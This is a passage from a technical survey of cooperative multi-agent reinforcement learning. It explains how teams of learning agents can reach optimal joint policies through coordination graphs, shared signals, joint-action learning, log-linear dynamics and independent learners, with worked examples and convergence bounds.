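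The team can miss the optimum even if agent 2 sees the actions of both agents 1 and 3. Suppose agents 1 and 3 see no other agent's action and both play 1, while agent 2 plays 1 only if both of them do. If either agent 1 or agent 3 alone switches to 0, agent 2 also plays 0 and the team earns 1 instead of 1.2. All the replies are best replies, but the team stays at 1.2, below the optimum. The theorem requires agent 3 to see agent 1's action as well, because agent 3 chooses before agent 2 and agent 2 has a link to agent 1.

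The order in which agents choose can greatly change the number of arrows. The table gives the requirements for ten agents with five actions each. In a star, one central agent has links to the other nine. An agent needs one table entry for each of its actions after each combination of actions it sees. Two agents can choose in the same turn if neither needs to see the other's action.

| Coordination graph and order | Arrows | Turns | Table entries per state |
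| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line, from one end to the other | 9 | 10 | 230 |
| Star, central agent first | 9 | 2 | 230 |
| Ring, one agent after the next | 17 | 10 | 1,030 |
| Star, central agent last | 45 | 10 | 12,207,030 |

Finding the best order is NP-complete, but Ding and colleagues give a simple heuristic. It builds the order from last to first, at each position choosing the agent that would need to see the fewest earlier actions.

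They also adapt Bertsekas's one-agent-at-a-time policy iteration to these policies. If the graphs meet the condition and agents keep their current action when it ties for best, the method reaches a team-optimal policy in finitely many rounds. In the crate-pushing example, it escapes the equilibrium where both agents always push backward. In the first round, agent 2 switches to pushing forward in the middle cell whenever agent 1 does. In the second round, agent 1 switches to pushing forward there. The third and fourth rounds make the same two changes for the start cell, after which the policy is optimal.

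A sparse coordination graph is a strong assumption when a game has many steps. To guarantee such a graph for every policy, Ding and colleagues assume that both the reward and the transition probabilities are sums over links. The assumption about transitions fails even for three robots that each control their own position, because the probability of their next joint position is a product of three terms.

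In Ding and colleagues' tests on one-step games with star, ring, tree and mesh graphs, both sparse and full dependency graphs led to the optimum, while agents that saw no other agents' actions often ended at a worse equilibrium. The gains were smaller in more complex simulations. For nine traffic signals with only local observations, either kind of graph gave slightly better results and faster learning than no graph. On a hard StarCraft II map, a sparse graph did better than the standard method QMIX, but a full graph did worse. Ding and colleagues suggest that policies with more inputs need more samples.

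### Delay and communication

If agents choose in sequence while the game is running, each has to wait for the actions it needs to see. If each choice and its message together take 10 milliseconds, ten agents in a full sequence need 100 milliseconds per step, while a star with the central agent first needs 20. The full sequence also requires 45 direct messages per step, or nine broadcasts. If a message is lost, later agents lack an input that their policies require.

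Agents that all see the full state can choose in sequence without sending messages. If the policies are deterministic, each agent can work out the earlier agents' actions. If the policies are random, the agents also need a shared list of random numbers. Each agent still has to compute the earlier actions before its own, but distillation removes this delay by letting each agent look up its own action directly. So in a fully observed game, the team needs to choose in sequence only during training. An agent that doesn't know what the others observe can't work out their actions this way.

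### A shared signal instead of an order

The Multi-Agent Transformer applies the sequential approach to large neural networks. An encoder reads all the agents' observations, and a decoder then produces their actions one at a time, each based on the actions before it. The chain rule holds for every order of agents, but the order can affect learning. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which agent 1 chooses first.

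| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −100 | 100 |

Early in training, agent 2 may respond to B with A, and the team loses 100. The algorithm uses the team's result to update both agents, so agent 1 becomes less likely to play B even though agent 2 made the mistake. The policy gradient would average out such errors over many samples, but a few bad early results can make agent 1 stop trying B before agent 2 learns to respond correctly. Some later methods also learn the order in which agents act, but ten agents have 3,628,800 possible orders.

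Zhao, Gao and Li also say that sequential methods of this kind are guaranteed to reach only a Nash equilibrium. They cite analyses of HATRPO, HAPPO and related methods, whose agents act separately. Zhao, Yang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for action-conditioned policies, but their theorem doesn't cover a Transformer trained with PPO.

Their own proposal, the Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT), replaces the order with a shared signal $c$, a vector that the network computes from all the observations. The agents then act at the same time:

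$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_c \pi^c(c\mid s)\prod_i\pi_i(a_i\mid s,c).$$

If the signal is random and has enough possible values, this formula can represent any joint policy. Two values are enough for the public coin. But CMAT computes $c$ deterministically, so its joint policy in each state is a product policy. CMAT can still represent an optimal policy, but (b, b) remains a local optimum in the coordination game, as it is for separate policies.

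A random signal would not guarantee the optimum either. Both agents could play b after every signal, and neither could gain by changing its reply alone. In the sequential version, agent 2 can see that agent 1 has played a and has a reason to match it. Zhao, Gao and Li's theoretical sketch of the random version relies on the claim that an equilibrium with unique best replies maximises the common payoff. The equilibrium (b, b) is a counterexample, since b is the only best reply to b.

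The CMAT paper claims no convergence guarantee and relies on experiments. In nine tasks from StarCraft II, simulated robotics and football, with five runs each, CMAT did better than the Multi-Agent Transformer and other methods in most cases. Two fine-tuned versions were the best in all nine, but they started from a fully trained CMAT, so they had extra training. CMAT doesn't necessarily save time. By default it refines the signal once per agent, so ten agents need ten passes through the decoder, one after another. It also needs a central controller that receives every observation, and the whole team depends on that controller working.

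## Can agents that observe each other's past actions learn the optimum?

Agents that act simultaneously and see each other's actions only afterwards can't respond to one another within a step, unlike agents that choose in sequence. Each agent can still learn $Q^*$ from the record of past joint actions, but all of them must then play their parts of the same optimal joint action.

### Learning the joint Q-function

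Claus and Boutilier call an agent that estimates a value for every joint action, rather than only for its own actions, a joint-action learner. In a game with several states, such an agent can use ordinary Q-learning with joint actions in place of single ones. After the team plays $a_t$ in state $s_t$, agent $i$ sees a payoff $r^i_t$ and the next state, and updates its table:

$$Q_i(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q_i(s_t,a_t)+\alpha_t\Big[r^i_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s_{t+1},a')-Q_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

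The maximum estimates the value of playing the best joint action from the next step on, even if the team plays something else, so the agents can explore freely while they learn. Each agent's table converges to $Q^*$ if the team keeps trying every joint action in every state and the step sizes $\alpha_t$ add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. This holds even if the agents see payoffs with different noise, because the noise averages out.

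Agents that observe each other's past actions can learn the optimum if every state has a single optimal joint action. Each agent finds the best joint action in its own table of joint-action values and plays its part. In the climbing game, two such agents would play (a, a) once they had learned the payoffs, however large the penalties for a mismatch. Learning the optimum is harder when a state has several optimal joint actions.

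### Conventions and noise

Boutilier's convention, a fixed order for breaking ties, works only if the agents see the same ties. Suppose each agent observes payoffs with independent symmetric noise in the penalty game, where (a, a) and (c, c) tie for best. Each agent is then equally likely to rank either joint action above the other, so half the time the two agents favour different ones and earn $-P$. More plays make their estimates more accurate but don't change this probability.

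Agents that see identical payoffs can avoid the problem by all running the same deterministic algorithm. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003), in *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, use R-max. It first assumes that every joint action leads to the highest possible reward forever, and corrects this assumption as data comes in. It always selects the best joint action according to its current model, so it either earns close to the optimum or tries something it has too little data on. Each agent runs its own copy. Because the copies receive the same data, they select the same joint action, and each agent plays its part.

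The agents still need to agree on an order among themselves to break ties within the algorithm, but they can do this through their actions. Each agent first plays all its actions in turn so that the others can count them. Then each picks an action at random, and the agent whose action is earlier in its own list comes first in the order. They don't need common names for their actions, since a joint action such as (3, 4) means that one agent plays its third action and the other its fourth.

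With high probability, the team's average reward is close to the optimum after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the payoff table, the required accuracy and the mixing time $T$, which measures how long an optimal policy takes to approach its long-run average. This number can be very large, because R-max treats a joint action as known in a state only after the team has played it there at least $(4|S|T R_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ times, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With ten states, $T=10$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 64 billion plays of each joint action in each state.

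$Q^*$ overstates the value of a state to the agents until they have settled on a joint action. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* deals with this by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the game, so that value iteration accounts for whether the agents have coordinated yet.

For example, suppose that at every step the team can either take a sure reward of 6 or play a game in which (a, a) and (b, b) yield 10 and mismatches yield 0. Agents without a convention choose between a and b at random, with equal probability, until they match, then repeat that joint action. Their first attempt yields only 5 on average, but if they match, they can get 10 at every later step. At $\gamma=0.9$, playing the game is worth 91, compared with 60 for the sure reward and the 100 given by $Q^*$. At $\gamma=0.2$, the sure reward is better, since it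 is worth 7.5 and the game is worth 6.9.

### Best replies to past play

Claus and Boutilier tested joint-action learners that have no convention, using single-state games. Each agent counts how often its partner has played each action and treats those frequencies as the partner's current policy, a method called fictitious play. The agent then uses its table of joint values to calculate the expected reward of each of its own actions. It mostly picks the best one, and explores less and less over time.

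Agents that observe each other's past actions ended at (b, b) in the climbing game. In the penalty game, they became less likely to reach an optimum as the penalty grew, and at $P=100$ they were almost certain to end at (b, b). Claus and Boutilier argue that if exploration fades suitably, the probability that the agents play a deterministic equilibrium tends to 1, but that equilibrium may not be optimal.

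Joint-action learners did only slightly better than independent learners, which estimate values for their own actions and ignore their partners. In a game with two optimal joint actions worth 10 each, both kinds learned to coordinate, and the joint-action learners were a little ahead on average over 100 trials. The extra information helps so little because a joint-action learner averages its values for joint actions over its beliefs about what its partner will do. This gives each of its own actions about the same value that an independent learner estimates directly.

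At (b, b) in the penalty game, both agents have a 10 in their tables and know they could do better, so one could try to lead the other to (a, a). If one switches to a after 1,000 rounds of (b, b), its partner will follow only when it believes that a has a probability above 1/6, which takes more than 200 rounds. The team loses 2 in each of those rounds, about 400 in all, and recovers the loss in 50 rounds at (a, a). For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, this would not be worthwhile. In the climbing game, the same attempt would take about 2,700 rounds.

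Claus and Boutilier tried cheaper ways to make agents more ambitious, using the penalty game with $P=10$:

- An optimistic rule scores each action by the highest payoff it could earn if the partner cooperated. It did badly, because a and c both score 10 and the agents have no way to choose the same one.
- A weighted rule multiplies that score by the believed probability that the partner will play the matching action. It reached an optimum every time.
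- A combined rule averages the optimistic score with the ordinary expected payoff. It also reached an optimum every time, and earned more along the way.

They describe these experiments as preliminary. The weighted rule works in the penalty game because it leaves out the penalty for a mismatch. In the two-action coordination game, a mismatch has a payoff of 0 anyway, so the weighted rule is the same as the ordinary best reply, and agents that expect each other to play b will stay at (b, b).

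### Optimal Adaptive Learning

Wang and Sandholm presented the first algorithm proved to converge to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in team Markov games with unknown payoffs. Optimal Adaptive Learning needs no convention and tolerates different noise for each agent. At every visit to a state, each agent does the following:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from past data, and computes a table of Q-values from them.
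2. It builds a virtual game for the state. A joint action pays 1 if its estimated value is within a small tolerance of the highest, and 0 otherwise.
3. It draws $k$ plays at random from the last $K$ joint actions in that state, and works out which of its own actions would earn most in the virtual game against the others' sampled actions.
4. It picks one of these best replies at random, with one exception. If the others did the same thing in every sampled play, and at least one of those plays pays 1, it repeats its own action from the most recent play that pays 1.

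Occasionally the agent ignores all this and explores at random. The tolerance and the amount of exploration both shrink over time.

The virtual game removes the incentive to stay at a suboptimal equilibrium. The following table gives the payoffs in Wang and Sandholm's three-agent game, with the actions of agents 2 and 3 at the top of each column.

| | 1,1 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 2,1 | 2,2 | 2,3 | 3,1 | 3,2 | 3,3 |
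| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 10 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 5 | −20 | 5 | −20 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −20 | −20 | 5 | −20 | 10 | −20 | 5 | −20 | −20 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | −20 | 5 | −20 | 5 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 10 |

The three joint actions worth 10 are optimal equilibria. The six worth 5 are suboptimal equilibria where the team gets stuck, because an agent that switches alone lowers the payoff from 5 to −20. In the virtual game, the payoff is 1 for the optimal joint actions and 0 for the other 24. At (1, 2, 3), an agent gets 0 whether it stays or switches alone, so it chooses at random. If agent 2 switches to 1, agent 3's only best reply is also 1, which brings the team to an optimum.

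Random choices between equally good replies can also move a team away from an optimum, which is why step 4 has an exception. Suppose two agents have a virtual game in which every joint action has a reward of 1 except (b, a), which has a reward of 0. At (a, b), either agent could switch alone without lowering the reward. If both choose at random, they switch together a quarter of the time and end up at (b, a). Under the exception, each repeats its last successful action, so the team stays at (a, b). Wang and Sandholm call this rule biased adaptive play, after the economist Peyton Young's adaptive play, which lacks the exception.

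### Why play settles on an optimum

The proof first assumes that the agents know the correct virtual game and don't explore. The last $K$ joint actions are then the state of a finite Markov chain. From any history, there is some chance that all the agents draw the same sample for $k$ rounds and respond the same way each time, which gives a run of $k$ identical plays. One agent can then draw its sample from this run and move towards an optimum, while the others draw theirs from older plays and keep their current actions.

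The agents can reach an optimum in at most $n$ moves of this kind. The memory must still contain the older plays throughout these moves, and $K\ge k(n+2)$ is long enough. Once the last $K$ plays are all the same optimal joint action, no agent changes its action again, so this state is absorbing. A finite Markov chain that can reach an absorbing state from every state eventually does so with probability 1.

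Exploration disturbs the chain less and less, so the chain's transition probabilities approach those of the undisturbed chain. The probability that the team is at a resting point therefore tends to 1. Exploration never stops completely, so the team still makes occasional mistakes, at a rate that tends to zero, and there may be no time after which it plays only optimal joint actions.

The agents must also learn the virtual game. Let $c$ be the smallest number of times the team has tried any joint action in any state. With probability 1, the error in the estimated Q-values is eventually at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln\ln c/c}$. The tolerance must shrink more slowly than this bound, or an agent could mistake noise for a real difference between two optimal joint actions. It must also shrink to zero, or the agent might never rule out slightly suboptimal joint actions.

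A tolerance of $c^{-1/4}$ meets both conditions. With 10,000 plays of each joint action and noise of standard deviation 1, the estimated difference between two equally good joint actions in a one-state game has a standard deviation of about 0.014. The tolerance is 0.1, so the agents will almost certainly recognise the tie. But if the second-best joint action is only 0.05 worse than the best, the agents need about 160,000 plays of each joint action before the tolerance is small enough to exclude it.

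Once all the agents have the same virtual game, Boutilier's convention works again, because everyone can take the first joint action with a payoff of 1. So the shrinking tolerance is enough to make the convention work, and biased adaptive play matters only for agents that have no common order.

### Log-linear learning

Another way to escape poor equilibria is to keep making mistakes, but to make costly ones rarely. In log-linear learning, the team repeats a one-shot game with payoff $u$. In each round, one randomly chosen agent revises its action and the others repeat theirs. The chosen agent plays $a_i$ with probability

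$$\frac{\exp\big(u(a_i,a_{-i})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(u(b,a_{-i})/\tau\big)},$$

where $a_{-i}$ are the others' latest actions and $\tau>0$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, the agent almost always plays a best reply.

In the long run, the team plays each joint action $a$ a share of the time proportional to $\exp(u(a)/\tau)$. To check this, take two joint actions $a$ and $a'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s action. Multiplying the weight of $a$ by the probability of moving from $a$ to $a'$ gives

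$$e^{u(a)/\tau}\cdot\frac1n\cdot\frac{e^{u(a')/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u(b,a_{-i})/\tau}}.$$

The other agents' actions are the same in both cases, so swapping $a$ and $a'$ leaves this expression unchanged. The team therefore moves from $a$ to $a'$ as often as from $a'$ to $a$, and the shares stay constant.

In the two-action coordination game at $\tau=0.25$, the shares are as follows.

| Joint action | Payoff | Weight | Share of time |
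| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a, a) | 2 | $e^8\approx 2{,}981$ | 98.1% |
| (b, b) | 1 | $e^4\approx 54.6$ | 1.8% |
| (a, b) | 0 | 1 | 0.03% |
| (b, a) | 0 | 1 | 0.03% |

The average payoff is 1.98. A team that starts at (b, b) doesn't stay there, because the revising agent plays action a about once in 56 rounds. Half the time, its partner revises next and also plays a. On average, the team reaches (a, a) after about 112 rounds.

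A lower temperature brings the team closer to the optimum but slows it down. At $\tau=0.1$, the share of (a, a) rises to 99.995%, but reaching (a, a) from (b, b) takes about 44,000 rounds. Penalties for mismatches also slow the team. If a mismatch gives a reward of −1 instead of 0, the long-run shares at $\tau=0.25$ barely change, but reaching (a, a) from (b, b) takes about 6,000 rounds.

In the climbing game at $\tau=1$, the team spends 97% of its time at the optimum. It takes roughly 3,300 rounds to get there from (b, b), because it can go through joint actions worth 0 and avoid those worth −30.

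### Logit-Q dynamics

Donmez and colleagues extend log-linear learning to team Markov games. At each visit to a state, the agents apply the rule above to that state's game, with their current Q-estimates as payoffs and the actions from the last visit as the others' latest actions. They then update the Q-value of the joint action they played:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\beta\Big[r_t+\gamma\,v(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

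Here $\beta$ is a step size that shrinks with the number of times the team has played $a_t$ in $s_t$. Ordinary Q-learning would set $v(s_{t+1})$ to the highest Q-value in the next state. Logit-Q instead sets it to the value of the team's recorded play in that state, so no agent has to search the joint actions for a maximum.

For each state, the agents can record either the frequencies of all past joint actions or only the most frequent joint action. They can revise their actions one at a time, or each agent can revise independently with probability $\delta$, which requires less coordination.

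Donmez and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the long-run error in the Q-estimates is at most $e_Q$. This bound depends on how the agents revise and record their actions. As before, $N$ is the number of joint actions.

| | Record of frequencies | Most frequent joint action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent revises at a time | $\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\tau\ln N$ | 0 |
| Agents revise independently | $\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(\tau\ln N+\dfrac{\Lambda(\delta)}{1-\gamma}\Big)$ | $\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\Xi(\delta)$ |

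The terms $\Lambda(\delta)$ and $\Xi(\delta)$ account for agents that revise at the same moment, and both vanish as $\delta$ approaches zero. The optimality gap of the recorded policy is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\,e_Q.$$

The Q-values and the recorded policy have zero error, but the agents' actual play still includes mistakes as long as $\tau$ is positive. The team therefore has to switch to the recorded policy to achieve the full optimum.

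The other bounds can be very loose. Suppose a team plays the coordination game forever with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.25$, revises one agent at a time and records frequencies. The true gap is 0.19, out of a best possible total of 20, while the bound is 66.

The proof relies on the Q-values changing much more slowly than the agents' actions. It divides the visits to a state into stretches of growing length. Within each stretch the Q-values are almost constant, so the frequency of each joint action has time to approach its frequency under log-linear learning. The value $v$ is then close to the highest Q-value, and the update behaves like joint Q-learning with a small error.

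To keep the Q-values changing slowly enough, the step size must shrink faster than one over the number of plays $c$. Donmez and colleagues suggest $1/((c+1)\ln(c+1))$. With this choice, the weight of early estimates falls only in proportion to $1/\ln c$. The team has to play the same joint action $10^{20}$ times before that weight falls to a tenth of what it was after 100 plays.

Their simulations converged much sooner. Three agents, each with two actions, played a game with three states and random payoffs, at $\gamma=0.6$, $\tau=0.05$ and $\delta=0.2$. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the Q-estimates of all four versions approached the optimal values. The versions with independent revisions were noisier early on. Policies based on the most frequent joint action became exactly optimal, and the other two came close. The agents began with different Q-values, which violates the theorem's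 assumptions, but the differences faded.

*Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* avoids the slow step sizes by keeping the Q-values fixed during episodes of growing length and updating them only between episodes. If only one agent revises at a time and values come from the most frequent joint action, the error again tends to zero. The agents must know the rewards and transition probabilities in this version, and they must all change episodes at the same time.

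### Assumptions and rates

| Method | Main assumptions | Result | Finite-time rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best replies to past play | Fading exploration, one state | Some equilibrium | None |
| R-max with a common order | Identical payoffs, known maximum reward | Near-optimal average reward | Polynomial in the size of the payoff table |
| Optimal Adaptive Learning | Enough memory, slowly shrinking tolerance | Optimal play in the limit | None |
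| Logit-Q | Identical payoffs and initial Q-values | Optimal Q-values, up to $e_Q$ | None |

*Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) gives the first finite-time bounds for log-linear learning that cover every one-shot potential game, and therefore every one-shot team game. The bounds are polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from the highest potential, and they allow for noisy payoffs.

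Suppose a mismatch in the coordination game gives a reward of $-P$, and the team must play (a, a) in all but a small fraction $\eta$ of rounds. This requires a temperature of about $1/\ln(1/\eta)$, and moving from (b, b) to (a, a) then takes about $2(1/\eta)^{1+P}$ rounds. This time is polynomial in $1/\eta$, but the exponent grows with the penalty. For $\eta=0.01$, the move takes about 200 rounds without a penalty and 2 million with a penalty of 2.

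In games with several states, all the methods that reach the optimum require the team to keep returning to every state. The crate-pushers would have to start again after each delivery, because the crate never leaves the goal. These methods also store a value for every joint action, and they still need millions of tries to find one rewarded joint action among 9,765,625.

Logit-Q with independent revisions depends least on what the other agents do. Donmez and colleagues prove that if all the other agents follow fixed deterministic policies, the remaining agent still learns a best reply, up to the same kind of error. An agent running R-max has no such guarantee, because it relies on the others to carry out their parts of the joint action it selects.

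## Can agents that see only the state and the payoff learn the optimum?

Logit-Q and Optimal Adaptive Learning rely on a record of past joint actions, which many agents don't have. A robot may see where its teammates are without knowing what commands their motors received. An independent learner sees only the state, its own actions and its own payoffs, and it stores one value for each of its actions in each state. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat) gives the example of seven agents with six actions each, which together store 42 values per state, while a table of joint actions has 279,936.

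Independent learners can find the optimum. If the game has no randomness, a simple optimistic rule is enough. In games with randomness, a slower method can keep the team at an optimal policy nearly all the time, but its worst-case search time grows exponentially with the number of states.

### A moving target

An independent learner's teammates are part of its environment, so the environment changes as they learn. In the two-action coordination game, suppose agent 2 plays a 90% of the time. Agent 1 then earns 1.8 on average from a and 0.1 from b. If agent 2 learns to play a only 10% of the time, these averages become 0.2 and 0.9, and agent 1's old estimates are wrong. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't apply, because it assumes a fixed environment.

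Exploration adds to the problem. If ten agents each explore 10% of the time, at least one of them explores in 65% of steps, so most payoffs depend partly on an exploratory action.

In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, Arslan and Yüksel (2015) cite a proof that ordinary Q-learning converges for two agents with a common payoff and one state. They knew of no such result for games with several states.

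### Counting only improvements

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed distributed Q-learning, in which each agent ignores disappointing results. After playing $a_i$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and moving to $s'$, agent $i$ updates

$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow\max\Big\{Q_i(s,a_i),\;r+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(s',b)\Big\}.$$

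The agent treats a low payoff as the result of a teammate's mistake. In the climbing game, agent 1's values therefore rise to 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, however often it receives the penalty of −30.

In a deterministic game, each value rises to the best total the agent can get from that action if its teammates cooperate:

$$Q_i(s,a_i)\;\to\;\max_{a_{-i}}Q^*(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

If the values start low enough, they never exceed this limit, because each update uses a reward and a next state that the team can reproduce at will. If the team keeps trying every joint action in every state, the values also rise at least as high as repeated Bellman updates would raise them, and those updates converge to the same limit.

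Agents also need a way to choose among several optimal joint actions. Each agent stores one action per state and replaces it only when another action's value becomes strictly higher. In the penalty game, suppose the team plays (a, a) before (c, c). Both agents' values for a rise to 10 at the same moment, so both store a. When they later try (c, c), the value of c only ties with that of a, so neither agent changes its stored action.

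Distributed Q-learning finds a team-optimal policy in every deterministic team Markov game, but its small tables don't reduce the number of joint actions the team may have to try.

### Misled by luck

An agent that remembers only the best payoff from each action can't tell whether that payoff was typical or lucky. Matignon and colleagues use a version of the climbing game in which (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average is still 7, but both agents record 14 for b the first time it pays 14. They then prefer b to a, which has a value of 11, and average 7 per step instead of 11.

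More data doesn't help, because the recorded values never fall. Even if (b, b) yielded 12 once in a hundred plays and 0 otherwise, the agents would eventually give up a guaranteed 11 for an average of 0.12. *Logical Team Q-learning* (2020) describes the algorithm's performance in random environments as very poor.

Randomness does not mislead optimistic agents if ranking actions by their luckiest outcomes gives the correct order. In the crate game, optimistic agents value pushing forward at 1 in the middle cell and 0.9 in the start cell, as if the crate never slipped. The true values are 0.976 and 0.857. The agents value pushing back at only 0.9 and 0.81, so they still choose the optimal policy.

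### Partial optimism

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lets values fall, but more slowly than they rise. It uses a learning rate $\alpha$ for good news and a smaller rate $\beta$ for bad news. If the agents keep playing (b, b) in the gamble, the value of b settles around the point where rises and falls balance:

$$\alpha(14-Q)=\beta Q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q=\frac{14}{1+\beta/\alpha}.$$

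This is below 11 only if $\beta/\alpha$ is above 0.27. But a similar calculation shows that while agent 2 explores uniformly, agent 1 values a above the safe action c only if $\beta/\alpha$ is below 0.2, so no fixed ratio meets both conditions.

Lenient learning makes agents less optimistic over time. An agent ignores most bad results when it first tries an action, and fewer as it chooses that action more often. Matignon and colleagues say the method's parameters are hard to tune.

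Their own recursive FMQ, for one-state games, instead measures the fraction $F$ of the time that an action produces its best payoff. The agent then values the action at $F$ times its best payoff plus $(1-F)$ times its average payoff. For the gamble, this gives $0.5\times14+0.5\times7=10.5$, just below the 11 from (a, a). If the gamble paid 16 or 0 instead, its value would be 12, and the agents would again choose it over the better joint action.

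Yongacoglu and colleagues note that hysteretic and lenient methods have only empirical support. *Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2004) presents a method with a proof for random games. As Matignon and colleagues describe it, each agent keeps a list of values, and all the agents select the same position in their lists. Each position then stands for one joint action, so an agent can average its payoffs without knowing what the others played. The lists grow with the number of joint actions, which removes the main advantage of learning independently.

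### Holding policies fixed

Arslan and Yüksel keep each agent's environment stationary while it learns. They divide time into long exploration phases, and each agent follows one deterministic baseline policy throughout a phase, apart from occasional random actions. Each agent can then use standard Q-learning to find its best replies.

At the end of the phase, an agent keeps its policy if that policy is close enough to a best reply in every state. Otherwise, it keeps the policy with probability $\lambda$, called inertia, and switches to a randomly chosen near-best reply with probability $1-\lambda$. All the agents then start a new phase.

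With inertia, the agents don't need to take turns. Suppose they are at (a, b) in the coordination game and $\lambda=1/2$. With probability 1/4, only agent 1 switches and they reach (b, b). With probability 1/4, only agent 2 switches and they reach (a, a). Otherwise they are still mismatched and try again after the next phase. They need two phases on average, and they end at the worse equilibrium half the time.

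The convergence theorem covers weakly acyclic games, in which agents can always reach a deterministic equilibrium by switching one at a time to best replies that are strictly better than their current policies. Every team Markov game is weakly acyclic, because each such switch raises the team's value. The theorem also requires that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other, and that the rates of random actions and the tolerances for near-best replies are small enough.

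If the phases are long enough, the probability that the agents are at an equilibrium eventually stays above $1-\varepsilon$. If the phases grow without limit, this probability tends to 1. If they grow fast enough, the agents settle on one equilibrium with probability 1.

Arslan and Yüksel tested the effect of phase length on a two-state version of the prisoner's dilemma, which is weakly acyclic but not a team game. The agents were at an equilibrium 26% of the time with phases of 10 steps, 93% with 100 steps, and 99% with 1,000.

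### Leaving when the score disappoints

Under this scheme, a team at (b, b) stays there. Yongacoglu and colleagues keep the phases but give each agent an aspiration level based on its own recent results. Their algorithm, Independent Team Q-learning, has four steps at the end of each phase:

1. Agent $i$ computes a score by adding the learned values of its current policy over all states: $S_i=\sum_s Q_i(s,\pi_i(s))$.
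2. It sets its aspiration to the best score from the previous $W$ phases, minus a small tolerance.
3. If the score reaches the aspiration, the agent updates its policy by best replies with inertia, as before. With a small probability $g_i$, it instead picks one of its deterministic policies uniformly at random.
4. If the score falls short, the agent picks a random policy with a much larger probability $\kappa_i$. Otherwise, it can use any update rule, including best replies.

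The score is highest only under team-optimal policies, where it equals the sum of $V^*(s)$ over all states. Under any other joint policy, even one in which the agent's own part is a best reply, the score is lower because the team's value never exceeds $V^*$ and is below it in at least one state. In the crate game, the score is 1.83 for the optimal policy, 0.98 if both agents push forward only in the middle cell, and 0 if they always push back.

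The learned scores are noisy, so an agent that remembered its best score forever might aspire to a level it could never reach again. The limited window makes the agent forget a lucky estimate after $W$ phases, whereas a distributed Q-learning agent never forgets one.

Consider the coordination game with $\gamma=0$, $g_i=0.01$ and $\kappa_i=1$, and suppose the agents know their scores accurately. They start at (b, b) and have never seen a score above 1, so they are satisfied. About once in 100 phases, one agent switches to a by chance. Both scores then fall to 0, and the agents choose at random until they match. Half the time they match at (a, a), and otherwise they return to (b, b), so reaching the optimum takes about 200 phases.

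After that, the agents treat a score of 1 as disappointing while a score of 2 remains in the window. If a random switch takes them away from (a, a), they keep choosing at random, even when they land on (b, b), and return to (a, a) after four phases on average. With a window of 50 phases, they spend about 96% of their time at the optimum.

### A bound on the time at the optimum

To analyse the method in general, Yongacoglu and colleagues first study an idealised process in which the agents know whether their joint policy is optimal. Let $p$ be the long-run share of phases the team spends at optimal policies, and let $|\Pi_i|=|A_i|^{|S|}$ be the number of agent $i$'s deterministic policies.

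At an optimal policy, every agent is already playing a best reply, so the team can leave only if some agent experiments. The probability of this is at most $\sum_i g_i$ per phase. At any other policy, all the agents experiment together and pick their parts of a given optimal policy with probability at least $\prod_i\kappa_i/|\Pi_i|$. In the long run, the team leaves the set of optimal policies as often as it enters it, so

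$$p\sum_i g_i\;\ge\;(1-p)\prod_i\frac{\kappa_i}{|\Pi_i|}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p\;\ge\;1-\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i g_i+\prod_i\kappa_i/|\Pi_i|}.$$

The agents can therefore spend any desired share of their time at the optimum if they experiment rarely enough when satisfied. The table shows what this requires for two agents with two actions each and $\kappa_i=0.5$.

| States | Policies per agent | Largest $\sum_i g_i$ that guarantees 95% | Longest average search, in phases |
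| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0033 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0008 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.000013 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.000000013 | 4,194,304 |

With ten states and phases of 10,000 steps, the longest average search is about 42 billion steps. A learner that could see joint actions would have only 40 values to estimate in this game. The two numbers differ because the bound relies on the agents guessing a whole optimal policy at once, whereas a learner with a table of joint actions can improve its choice in each state separately. The sampling lower bound for one state grows with the number of joint actions $N$, but the number of joint policies is $N^{|S|}$, which is about 95 trillion for ten agents with five actions each and two states.

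The bound is pessimistic when best replies help the team find the optimum, because it has to hold for any update rule in step 4. The idealised process assumes that agents recognise an optimal policy at once. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the aspiration test works only if the Q-values are accurate and the team has played an optimal policy within the window.

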